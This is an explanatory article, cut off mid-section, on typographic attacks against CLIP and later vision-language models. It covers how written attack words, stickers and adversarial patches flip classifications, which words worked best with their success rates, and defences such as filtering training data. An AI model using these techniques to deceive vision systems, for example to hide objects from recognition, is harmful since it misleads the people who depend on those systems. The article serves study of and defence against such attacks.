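# Typographic attacks on vision-language models: how written words make machine vision misidentify objects

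## How CLIP matches pictures to words

A typographic attack is readable text in a scene or an image that makes a vision model misidentify what the picture shows. The misleading word or phrase is called the attack word. In the best-known example, described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and a model called CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers later found the same weakness in chat models, driving systems and robots. It also matters for systems that recognise military targets, which people were already trying to deceive by other visual means. The weakness comes from the way CLIP connects pictures with words.

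### Training on captions

The AI company OpenAI released CLIP (short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) in January 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text. Depending on the version of CLIP, the list has between 512 and 1,024 numbers. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a sentence directly, using cosine similarity:

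$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space with several hundred dimensions. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Before training, these similarities mean nothing. OpenAI gave them meaning with 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. The training task, as OpenAI's *CLIP* describes it, is to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to a given image. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) sets out the mechanics. A batch of N image-caption pairs gives an N × N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders so that each diagonal entry beats the rest of its row (the right caption for this image) and the rest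 of its column (the right image for this caption). For image i, with $s_{ij}$ as its similarity to caption j, the quantity to make small is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(a \, s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(a \, s_{ij})}$$

where a is a scale factor that training also adjusts. There is a matching term for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training, because the only signal is the contrast between the right partner and the wrong ones. Nobody has to draw up a list of objects or mark where they are. OpenAI had first tried training a model to predict the text from the image and ran into trouble scaling it up; the contrastive task turned out to be 4 to 10 times more efficient, measured by how well the model then classified ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

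Notice that the formula contains no notion of an "object". Anything in the picture that helps to single out the caption lowers the loss.

SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP, changes the training task somewhat. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the competition across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision, for every image-text pair, about whether the two belong together. The score for a pair is the similarity times a learned scale, plus a learned constant. CLIP and SigLIP are both contrastive models, meaning models that score how well an image matches a text, and they are more alike with respect to typographic attacks than their different loss functions suggest.

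### From similarities to a label

OpenAI trained CLIP to match captions, but most people use it to classify. In zero-shot classification the model chooses among labels supplied as text, with no training on those labels. The user writes the candidates and puts each into a template such as "a photo of a …". The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the program computes one cosine similarity per label. It then multiplies the similarities by the scale and converts them to probabilities with a function called the softmax:

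$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(a \, s_k)}{\sum_l \exp(a \, s_l)}$$

In an invented example, a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to the label "clock" and 0.27 to the label "taxi". Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives scores of 25 and 27. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the odds in favour of "taxi" are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1. The output is about 12% for "clock" and 88% for "taxi".

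That confident-looking answer rests on a difference of 0.02 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. If both labels had scored 0.25, the split would have been even. Each 0.01 of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a gap of 0.05 would give odds of nearly 150 to 1. To get the answer "taxi" for a picture of a clock, someone only needs to include something that raises the picture's match with "taxi" slightly above its match with "clock". The clock does not have to look like a taxi, and the picture can match "clock" as well as it did before.

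Even correct labels normally have similarities well below 1. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes a "modality gap" in both CLIP and SigLIP, in which image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. It also notes that people usually apply a softmax over the candidate labels to SigLIP too, although SigLIP is trained differently. SigLIP adds the same constant to every label's score, so the constant cancels out in the softmax, and the clock-and-taxi arithmetic still works with SigLIP's scale in place of 100.

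The probabilities also have to add up to 100% across the labels the user supplies. If the only labels are "clock" and "taxi", CLIP will divide the full 100% between them, even for a photograph of a banana. In a more harmful case, OpenAI gave CLIP a list of race categories and a few terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and CLIP put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. When OpenAI added the label "child" and used the same images, the rate fell to about 8.7%. CLIP's percentages therefore show how well each label fits compared with the others, and they are a poor guide to whether any of them is right.

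### Patches and the class token

To turn pictures into embeddings, some versions of CLIP use a convolutional network, an older design, and others use a vision transformer, which OpenAI found to be about three times more compute-efficient. Most later research on typographic attacks concerns vision transformers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design by adapting the transformer, the standard network for language, to pictures. The encoder cuts the image into square patches of P × P pixels, so an image of height H and width W gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The CLIP version ViT-L/14 takes 224 × 224 pixel images and uses 14-pixel patches, which makes a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of numbers, passes it through a linear projection and adds a position embedding, a learned list of numbers that marks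 where the patch came from. The result is a patch token, the position in the transformer that represents that patch.

The encoder adds one extra position, the class token, to this sequence. This token gathers information from the whole image, and its final state serves as the image's representation. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, every head in a layer computes how much weight to give to all the tokens, including that one, and passes it a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The "Large" size that Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined has 24 layers with 16 heads in each.

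The class token starts as the same learned list of numbers for every image, so any information it ends up with about a particular image must have reached it through attention heads. In principle, this makes it possible to trace where that information came from. The design has no separate channel for writing and doesn't mark patches as text or objects, so information from a patch with part of a letter in it reaches the class token the same way as information from a patch with part of an apple in it.

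### Adding a language model

CLIP on its own can only compare images and text, so it cannot answer a question or describe a scene. A generative vision-language model, which is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text, can do both.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA, an influential early vision-language model, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its vision encoder, which turns an image into embeddings, is CLIP's ViT-L/14. LLaVA uses the encoder's grid of patch features, $Z_v$, instead of its single embedding for the whole image. It multiplies each feature by a matrix $W$ to get a list of numbers as long as the one the language model uses for a word: $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. The language model, Vicuna, receives these visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the user's question and generates its answer token by token.

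Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the matrix and the language model together. For the chatbot version, this second stage used 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, which a text-only model had written from captions and object positions. CLIP's encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so LLaVA inherited its image representation unchanged, including any quirks.

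Newer models keep the three parts and change the details. Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder with about 417 million parameters. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones down to 256 visual tokens before the language model receives them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an encoder that starts from SigLIP 2, followed by a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. The Qwen team froze the encoder only for a first alignment stage, then trained all the parts together. It also deliberately trained the model to read text in images, using some 30 million collected samples and about as many synthetic ones in further languages.

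Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the vision encoder matters in such a combination. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they joined 70 encoders to three small language models and ran each of the 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. They also devised a score that compares an encoder's representations with those of the language model before the two are trained together. For a given language model, this score predicted the ranking of the encoders with correlations between 0.82 and 0.90. The encoder apparently determines a good deal of what the finished model can do with a picture. However, Yang and colleagues kept their encoders frozen, as in LLaVA, so the result may transfer less well to models like Qwen3-VL, where the encoder continues to train.

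A generative model usually has no list of candidate labels, and it does not apply a final softmax over similarities. A multiple-choice question supplies a list of options, but the model processes them as part of the prompt. The calculation in the clock and taxi example therefore does not apply directly. However, the model uses the same kind of encoder as CLIP, in which writing and objects pass through the same patches.

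### Fixed lists and open vocabularies

Many vision systems in use have no connection with language. A closed-set detector, for example, takes no text input and is trained to find a fixed list of object types. (A detector marks where each object is in the image, whereas a classifier only names what the image shows.) *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) gives the usual example of a detector for the 80 categories of COCO, a standard photographic dataset. The detector works well within those categories and fails on anything else. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers have to retrain such a detector to add a category.

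An open-vocabulary classifier accepts any label written as text and is usually built on a contrastive model. Open-vocabulary detectors also locate objects. One of them, OWL-ViT, starts from encoders trained on image-text pairs, as in CLIP, and adapts them to draw boxes around whatever the prompt names. Someone still has to supply the list of categories when the system runs, as *VL-SAM-v3* (2026) notes, although some newer "open-ended" systems have a vision-language model generate the names. OpenAI reported early on that CLIP's classifications could change with the phrasing of a label and that finding a good phrasing sometimes took trial and error. Five years later, *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) introduced a benchmark for the same problem, which holds the image and the intended category fixed and varies only the wording of the prompt.

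Closed-set detectors and open-vocabulary classifiers represent categories differently, and this difference is crucial for typographic attacks. In a closed-set detector, "taxi" is an output number, and the letters of the word appear nowhere in the system. In an open-vocabulary classifier, "taxi" is a text embedding, which training has moved closer to the embeddings of images whose captions contained that word. The same embedding space can therefore represent both the writing in a picture and the label being tested. A closed-set detector might still use lettering as a visual cue, for instance if most of the taxis in its training photographs had the word on the roof. But it has no general link between written words and categories, and OpenAI lists reading among the abilities that standard ImageNet models do not develop.

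### Fooling classifiers before 2021

Closed-set systems had well-known weaknesses of another kind years before CLIP. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They found that changes too faint to notice could make a network label a photograph "ostrich" even though it had classified the original correctly. They named such images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less harm. When heavy noise made handwritten digits barely readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly, but it got none of the adversarial versions right. The attackers needed access to the network itself to find the changes, because the search follows the network's error. Security researchers call this white-box access.

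Some of the examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, though often only a minority did. With two similar digit classifiers, examples made for one caused error rates of 6.6% or 20.3% in the other, depending on which classifier they were made for. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) turned this into a method for attackers with no inside access. They send the target system images they have made, record the labels it returns, train a substitute network on those labels and compute adversarial examples against the substitute. This black-box attack requires only query access to the target and the skill and computing power to train the substitute.

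Faint pixel changes tend to stop fooling a classifier when a camera photographs the object from varying angles and in varying light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by optimising over a range of simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors at once. They computed a surface pattern to make a model turtle register as a rifle, a target chosen at random, and printed the turtle on a colour 3D printer. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier InceptionV3 labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. It classified a printed turtle without the pattern correctly every time. A baseball patterned to register as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100 photographs. For both objects, the researchers had full access to InceptionV3 and its gradients, which indicate how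 each change to the input changes the output.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a conspicuous attack, a printed pattern computed by optimisation that makes a classifier err when it is in view. Brown and colleagues optimised the pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that one sticker would work in scenes the attacker had never photographed. In their demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had computed that sticker with full access to five classifiers, including VGG16. In a black-box test, they computed a patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth that they had held out. This also worked, but the patch had to be considerably larger than in attacks on a single known image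 and model. Against a third-party phone app, the sticker had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the same kinds of scenes. The picture fooled the classifiers far less often than the computed pattern did.

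## 2021: written labels change CLIP's answers

In March 2021, two months after CLIP's release, Goh and colleagues published the apple experiment in the online journal Distill. It appeared near the end of a long article mostly about CLIP's individual neurons. A neuron is one of the many numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and researchers say it "fires" when the number is high. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed attacking it with text, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests.

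### Neurons for a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that each responded to one particular person. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for drawings of her and for her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar artificial neurons, which they called multimodal neurons, in every version of CLIP they examined. One of them fires for photographs of spiders, for Spider-Man in costume, for comic-book drawings of him and for an image of the word "spider". For comparison, they showed that a face-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of people but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

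To find out what a neuron responds to, the team collected the images that made it fire most, used optimisation to generate new images that made it fire strongly, and fed the network English words rendered as pictures. They mainly studied a mid-sized convolutional version of CLIP called RN50-x4. In a sample of 50 neurons from its last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the team could make no sense of the remaining 6%. Concepts don't always have their own neuron. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the OpenAI team reported never finding a San Francisco neuron.

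The neurons that matter most for typographic attacks fire for both an object and certain writing. A "finance" neuron fires for piggy banks and for a string of dollar signs. Another fires for waste containers and for the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". When such a neuron fires, the later stages of the network receive the same number whether the cause was the object or the writing.

Goh and colleagues also tested how much of a word's meaning CLIP's image encoder captures. They ran pictures that each showed only one word through the encoder and subtracted the average output over many words, to remove what all pictures of text have in common. The resulting lists of numbers behaved much like a language model's word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which is similar only in spelling. The encoder also has neurons for spelling,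 such as one that detects the ending "-ing".

A "positivity" neuron in CLIP fired for "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. But the team found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It could recognise Arabic or Chinese writing as such, and the neurons for the corresponding regions fired. An attack word in Arabic script would presumably have pushed this version of CLIP towards things it associated with the Middle East, whatever the word meant.

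### How a word outweighs an object

The simplest way to see why these neurons allow an attack is to look at a linear probe. This is a small classifier that researchers train on top of a frozen network. It gives each class k a weight $w_{kj}$ for every neuron j, multiplies the weights by the neurons' activations $x_j$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j w_{kj} \, x_j$$

CLIP chooses the class with the highest score. Goh and colleagues trained a version for ImageNet's 1,000 classes that used only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its top five answers 56.4% of the time, which is poor for a classifier but surprisingly good for so few neurons. With so few weights, researchers can see which neurons make up each class. Gizmodo reported that "piggy bank" combines the finance neuron with a neuron for dolls and toys. When the team drew dollar signs over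 a picture of a standard poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for "poodle" is 3 times the activation of a dog neuron, and the score for "piggy bank" is 2 times the activation of a finance neuron plus 2 times that of a toy neuron. For a photograph of a fluffy poodle, the activations are 1 for dog, 0.5 for toy and 0 for finance, so "poodle" wins by 3 to 1. Adding dollar signs to the photograph raises the finance activation to 1.5. The dog and toy activations stay the same, so "poodle" still scores 3, but "piggy bank" now scores 4 and wins.

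Zero-shot classification works in nearly the same way, except that the weights come from the label's text. Goh and colleagues showed that, if one ignores where things are in the picture, the score is approximately

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{x^{T} W t}{\|x\| \, \|t\|}$$

Here x is the neuron activations, as before, t is the label's embedding and W is a fixed matrix. For each label, $W t$ is a list of weights on the image neurons, like the weights in a linear probe. An image therefore scores higher for the label "piggy bank" when certain neurons fire, and writing in the image can make some of those neurons fire.

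The team used this account to find attacks. They searched for neurons sensitive to particular text and found "trash" for the class "waste container", "meow" for "Siamese cat" and the dollar signs for "piggy bank". Because the researchers used the neurons to choose which words to try, these attacks are better evidence for the explanation than one fitted to the apple afterwards would have been. The attacks don't show which parts of the network carry the writing to those neurons. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes how later research traced this to particular attention heads in the vision-transformer versions of CLIP.

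### From one apple to 1,000 photographs

For the physical test, Goh and colleagues put wrong labels on several common household items and photographed them. The labels often changed CLIP's classification. In the example that became famous, they attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty. Because these items were too few to measure how often the attack works, the team also built an automated version.

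The program took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and printed the attack text on each of them eight times, always in the same font and at the same eight positions, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. Before the attack, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. An attack succeeded only if the attacker's class became the model's top answer, and it did not count if the model had already given that answer for the clean picture. These are the results for four of the attack texts, using linear probes:

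| Target class | Attack text | Average share of pixels changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues report that their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing around 7% of the pixels. None of these four reaches that rate. The 97% may come from another attack word or from the zero-shot tests that Voss ran alongside the linear probes.

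An attack counts as a success only if the text makes one particular class, out of 1,000, the model's top answer. A picture that changes from "beagle" to some unrelated wrong answer counts as a failure, so the 46.5% for "meow" doesn't mean that the model got the other 53.5% right. But the percentages are for good attack words, and a word picked at random would probably do worse. Besides looking through the neurons, the team ran a brute-force search over ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked well as attacks, and found "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library".

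One of the article's examples is a photograph of a chihuahua. Without text, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua" at only 17.5%, followed by "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3% and several other breeds. With "pizza" printed on the photograph eight times, the top answer was "pizza" at 83.7%. The model's low initial confidence about the breed made this a fairly easy target. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also moved into the top five, although none of those words was in the picture. Matching the letters p-i-z-z-a against a label would not do this. The text seems to have raised the model's score for food in general, as one would expect if it acted through neurons that represent topics.

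Neither "meow" nor the dollar signs are the name of the class they produce. Most later research used attack words that match the target class exactly. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) returned to text that doesn't match, along with graphical symbols such as logos, and searched automatically for the ones that worked. Some combinations had a 100% success rate. A defender who checks pictures only for the names of known classes would miss these attacks.

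### Weaker and stronger than a printed patch

Goh and colleagues called their success rates competitive with those of the adversarial patches that Brown and colleagues had computed four years earlier, although the two teams had attacked different models. The typographic attack is weaker in that it works only on models with multimodal neurons, whereas people can compute a patch against any image classifier. But it needs no computation and no access to the model, and Goh and colleagues wrote that it was available to any adversary, "including six year olds".

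This changes who can attack a system, because someone who writes "iPod" on a piece of paper only has to know or guess that the system was built on something like CLIP. The attacker doesn't have to test anything in advance, though the spread between 36.4% and 95.4% suggests that testing a few words would help.

The article also makes a comparison with the Stroop effect in psychology. People are slower and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word for a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP pictures of this kind and had it choose the ink colour by zero-shot classification, and its error rate was very high. People can compensate for the harder task by taking longer, but CLIP cannot, because it performs the same amount of computation for every picture.

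In both the Stroop test and the attack on CLIP, a written word interferes with a task in which it should play no part. The parallel is limited, though. People taking a Stroop test mostly get the colour right in the end, and they don't mistake an apple for a music player because of a note stuck to it.

### Stickers against pixels

Within days, the researcher Stanislav Fort asked how this new attack compared with faint pixel changes. He had already shown in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that such changes fool CLIP easily, typically after fewer than 100 steps of optimisation. The changes still worked when he replaced the target label with a related description.

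In the follow-up, *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort wrote ten class names by hand on paper, cropped them out and pasted them onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as "bird", "frog" and "truck". He first gave each picture its correct name. This raised CLIP's accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures from 87.37% to 100%, correcting all 1,263 earlier mistakes, such as a frog misclassified as a bird.

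The perfect score shows how well CLIP can read handwriting when it has only ten possible answers and the sticker spells out one of them. It isn't a success rate for the attack, because these stickers gave the correct names. Fort also pasted on wrong names and showed several pictures in which CLIP answered with the name on the sticker, but he did not report how often this happened.

Fort then altered the pixels of pictures that already had stickers on them. CLIP classified one picture of a bird as a deer after he added a "deer" sticker, then as an automobile, with 98% confidence, after he made an imperceptible change to the whole picture. Stickers naming the correct object did not prevent pixel changes from fooling CLIP. When he alternated the two attacks on one picture, adding a "truck" sticker, then altering the pixels to make CLIP answer "dog", then adding another sticker, CLIP's answer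 generally matched the latest attack.

Fort found that changing an image's pixels was a stronger attack on CLIP than adding text. But his pixel changes required white-box access to CLIP and control over the exact digital image, while a person with a sticker needed neither. Fort thought that the sticker should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense.

Ten days later, after a conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Yihui Quek, Fort restricted the pixel changes to one part of the picture at a time. When he altered only the area outside the sticker, the attack worked almost as well, with 96% for "automobile". When he altered only the sticker, the same amount of change often failed to flip the answer. CLIP's reading of the word was apparently harder to disturb than its recognition of the rest of the scene, though Fort noted that the sticker's small area could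 also explain this. In one of these failed attempts, the probability of the bird that was actually in the picture went up. Fort thought he had partly damaged CLIP's ability to read the sticker, which reduced the word's influence on the answer.

He also moved an altered "deer" sticker onto new pictures. The probabilities of "deer" and of "automobile", the class he had optimised the sticker for, both rose slightly, but CLIP still classified the pictures correctly. The alterations depended on the original background and also made the word less effective. An ordinary handwritten sticker doesn't depend on the background, so it works on many different pictures.

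### When the picture wins

In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) varied the text. They offered CLIP the ImageNet class names as labels and ran ResNeXt, a classifier with no language component, on the same pictures. They wrote that CLIP tends to "read first, look later".

Some of their examples fit this well. CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also chose the label "bee" when the written word was "beetle", which was not one of the labels. The two words share their first three letters and both name insects, so either spelling or meaning could explain this result. CLIP classified the word "web", decorated with a spider's web, as "web site".

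Written words did not always change CLIP's answer. A small "bike" printed over a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence in the car, whereas "mountain bike" and "oxcart" in larger letters changed the answer. On a photograph of a French loaf, black letters changed the answer but red ones didn't. The words "meat loaf" changed the answer for an empty crossword puzzle, but had to be much larger when the background was full of other words. When the researchers built letters out of pictures of a spider's web, CLIP identified the web rather than the word they spelled. It still identified a garden spider shown with writing as a garden spider, with 81% confidence, and a purse with the word "bag" on it as a purse.

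These cases suggest that "read first, look later" is too strong a description of CLIP. Writing overrides the object when it is large, high in contrast, separate from other text and close to one of the candidate labels. Even then there are exceptions, as misspellings worked on a golf ball but not on an apple. Noever and Noever constructed their examples one at a time and reported no success rates, so the paper is a useful list of factors to vary but provides little evidence of how much each one matters.

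They also suggested that logos could act as camouflage, so that an animal emblem, a flag or foreign lettering on an airliner might hide it from a model that reads text. Their evidence that this would work on a real aircraft was modest. CLIP classified the Hawaiian Airlines logo, which contains no aircraft, as a type of plane when the lettering was present and as other things when it was absent.

### Whether the labels are to blame

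Shah raised a more basic objection in the Alignment Newsletter. CLIP had to complete a caption like "an image of …" with exactly one of ImageNet's class names, and no class is called "apple with a note on it". A model whose embedding recorded both the apple and the note would still have to pick a single class. Shah warned against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod". The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem was already solved, and pointed to demonstrations in which better prompts greatly reduced the errors. In the next issue, Shah cited these demonstrations as evidence that CLIP does register an apple with a piece of paper on it.

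Part of this is clearly right, since information about the object survives in the embedding. In the chihuahua example, "Chihuahua" was still the highest-ranked dog after the attack, at 1.5%. In another of the article's pictures, CLIP classified a meerkat covered with the word "iPod" as an iPod at 95.5%, but its next few answers included "weasel", "meerkat" and "mongoose". The probability of Fort's bird rose again when he damaged the sticker.

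An extra label that describes the attack could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the apple picture has a similarity of 0.24 to "Granny Smith", 0.28 to "iPod" and 0.31 to "an apple with a label that reads iPod". With a scale of 100 and only the first two labels, CLIP gives "iPod" 98%. When the user adds the third, it gets 95% and "iPod" drops to about 5%. But the odds of "iPod" over "Granny Smith" are still 55 to 1, because the new label doesn't change the similarity of the other two. The user also has to foresee the attack to write such a label. Covering every ImageNet class with every other class name written on it would take 999,000 additional labels, and these would still miss words that aren't class names, such as "meow". A more general label such as "an apple with writing on it" would reduce the number needed, but someone would have to check that CLIP doesn't choose it for ordinary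 pictures of apples with supermarket stickers.

The linear-probe results are harder to reconcile with the view that prompts are the problem, because a linear probe has no prompt. In the probe, "waste container" is a class number with a set of weights learned from photographs, and the word "trash" appears nowhere. The attack still succeeded on 95.4% of the pictures. A classifier with a fixed list of classes is therefore vulnerable if its developers built it on CLIP's features, even though it accepts no text. The Stroop test is also evidence against blaming the prompts. According to slides on the work of Goh and colleagues, the prompt was "my favorite word, written in the color" followed by a colour. Although this prompt described the picture as a written word and named an ink colour, the error rate was still very high.

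A linear probe still has to choose one class, so the forced choice could be causing the errors. If it were the main cause, models that face the same choice on the same pictures should fail about equally often. They did not on *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of objects with handwritten notes. OpenAI's smallest convolutional CLIP, RN50, identified 97.76% of the objects correctly without an attack word and 36.61% with one. SigLIP went from 99.22% to 81.40%, and OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o from 99.48% to 96.82%. A forced choice allows the written word to displace the correct answer, but how often this happens depends on how much weight the model gives to the writing. The embedding still contains some information about the apple, but that doesn't help anyone who acts on the label.

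Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also attributed the problem to what the model had learned. In an interview for *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021), he discussed the attack together with CLIP's stereotypes, such as a "Middle East" neuron that also fires for images of terrorism. He thought that relatively few additional training examples, designed for the purpose, could correct these unwanted associations.

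## 2022–2023: why CLIP learns to read, and the first defences

Sutskever attributed CLIP's mistakes to what it had learned, and researchers soon searched its training data to find out why it reads. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) hypothesised that CLIP confuses words with objects because text on products, signs and labels so often appears next to the thing it names. In 2023, two other teams compared the captions in large training sets with the writing in the pictures and found that many captions repeat that writing, so training directly rewards reading.

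### Captions that repeat the picture

During training, CLIP has to match each image with the right caption from the 32,768 in a batch. Suppose 100 of the images are book covers, each captioned with the book's title. A model that recognises books but can't read can narrow the choice to 100 captions and, at best, give each a probability of 1%. The loss for each cover is then −log 0.01, or about 4.6. A model that reads the titles can give the right caption a probability of nearly 100%, which brings the loss close to 0. If enough captions repeat the words in their pictures, the model will learn to read.

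To measure how often captions repeat the words in their images, Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. The software found writing in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one word of the caption also appeared in the picture. On average, about 15% of a caption's words appeared in its picture, or 30% when the team counted near matches to allow for software misreadings.

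These counts don't show whether a picture would have matched its caption without the writing. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, judged this by hand for 500 pairs from LAION:

| What in the image matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The visual content (no writing in the image) | 46.7% |
| The visual content (the writing is unrelated) | 9.8% |
| Both the visual content and the writing | 19.1% |
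| Only the writing | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

The pairs in which only the writing in the image matches the caption, many of them book covers, push a model hardest towards reading. Their share is a rough estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs it used to train the original CLIP, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count on them. LAION probably has more of these captions than the web as a whole, because its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to select the images. They discarded pairs whose image and caption had a similarity below about 0.28, and CLIP gives higher similarities when the caption's words are in the picture. When Lin and colleagues painted over the writing, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. As a control, they painted over areas with the shapes of text from other images, and the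 average fell only to 0.326. In Conceptual 12M, which its makers did not filter with CLIP, 37% of images had writing in them, and only 6% of caption words appeared in the picture.

A model trained on LAION-2B therefore learns from pictures that an earlier model selected partly by reading them. When Lin and colleagues showed such a model pictures of single words, the average similarity to the correct word was 0.368, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. (*SCAM* later compared training sets across many more models.)

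### Training without the writing

If captions that repeat the words in a picture are the cause, a model that never sees such pictures should be much harder to attack. Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Less is More* (2023), using 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. About 40% of the images contained writing. They trained the same version of CLIP for the same number of steps on each of four variants of the data. They then printed a wrong class name on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, choosing the class that OpenAI's CLIP was most likely to confuse with the right one, such as "goose" for a duck.

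| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Accuracy with a wrong name printed |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| A random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, with the writing blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| The 0.7 billion without writing | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Removing images with writing from the training data reduced the attack's damage from 33 percentage points to 2. Training on a random sample of the same size did not help, so the smaller number of images cannot be the reason. This is strong, direct evidence for the training-data explanation, because only the data changed. The poor result for blurring is harder to explain, because the team blurred the words until people could no longer read them. With a larger model, ViT-L/14, removing the images raised accuracy under attack from 41.5% to 74.6%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures rose by only 0.3 points.

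Cao and colleagues acknowledged that the filtered model may also lose the ability to read, but thought that a separate text-recognition program should do this job anyway. How much a model loses depends on its task. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another vision-language model, on 3 million images without writing and compared it with a version trained on a random sample. On ordinary photographs, the version trained without writing found the right caption slightly more often (66.5% against 65.5%). On TextCaps, where the captions depend on text in the picture, it scored only 48.7%, against 72.5% for the other version. That would be a serious loss for a system that has to recognise shop signs, packaging or the markings on a vehicle.

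Maini and colleagues proposed a compromise, a filter that covers the writing in each image, recomputes the image's similarity to its caption and discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. A photograph of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" can stay, since the bottle still matches the caption "vintage wine", but the filter removes most book covers. On a pool of 64 million pairs, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small convolutional CLIP from 26.3% to 32.5%. In a separate experiment, adding pairs in which only the writing matched the caption hurt accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled pictures, whereas pairs in which the writing and the rest of the picture both matched were as useful as pictures without writing. The filter was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and the training data it leaves would still include many pictures in which reading helps.

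Filtering also requires training a model from scratch, which can take hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time. Three teams instead tried to repair the CLIP models already in use.

### A projection that discards spelling

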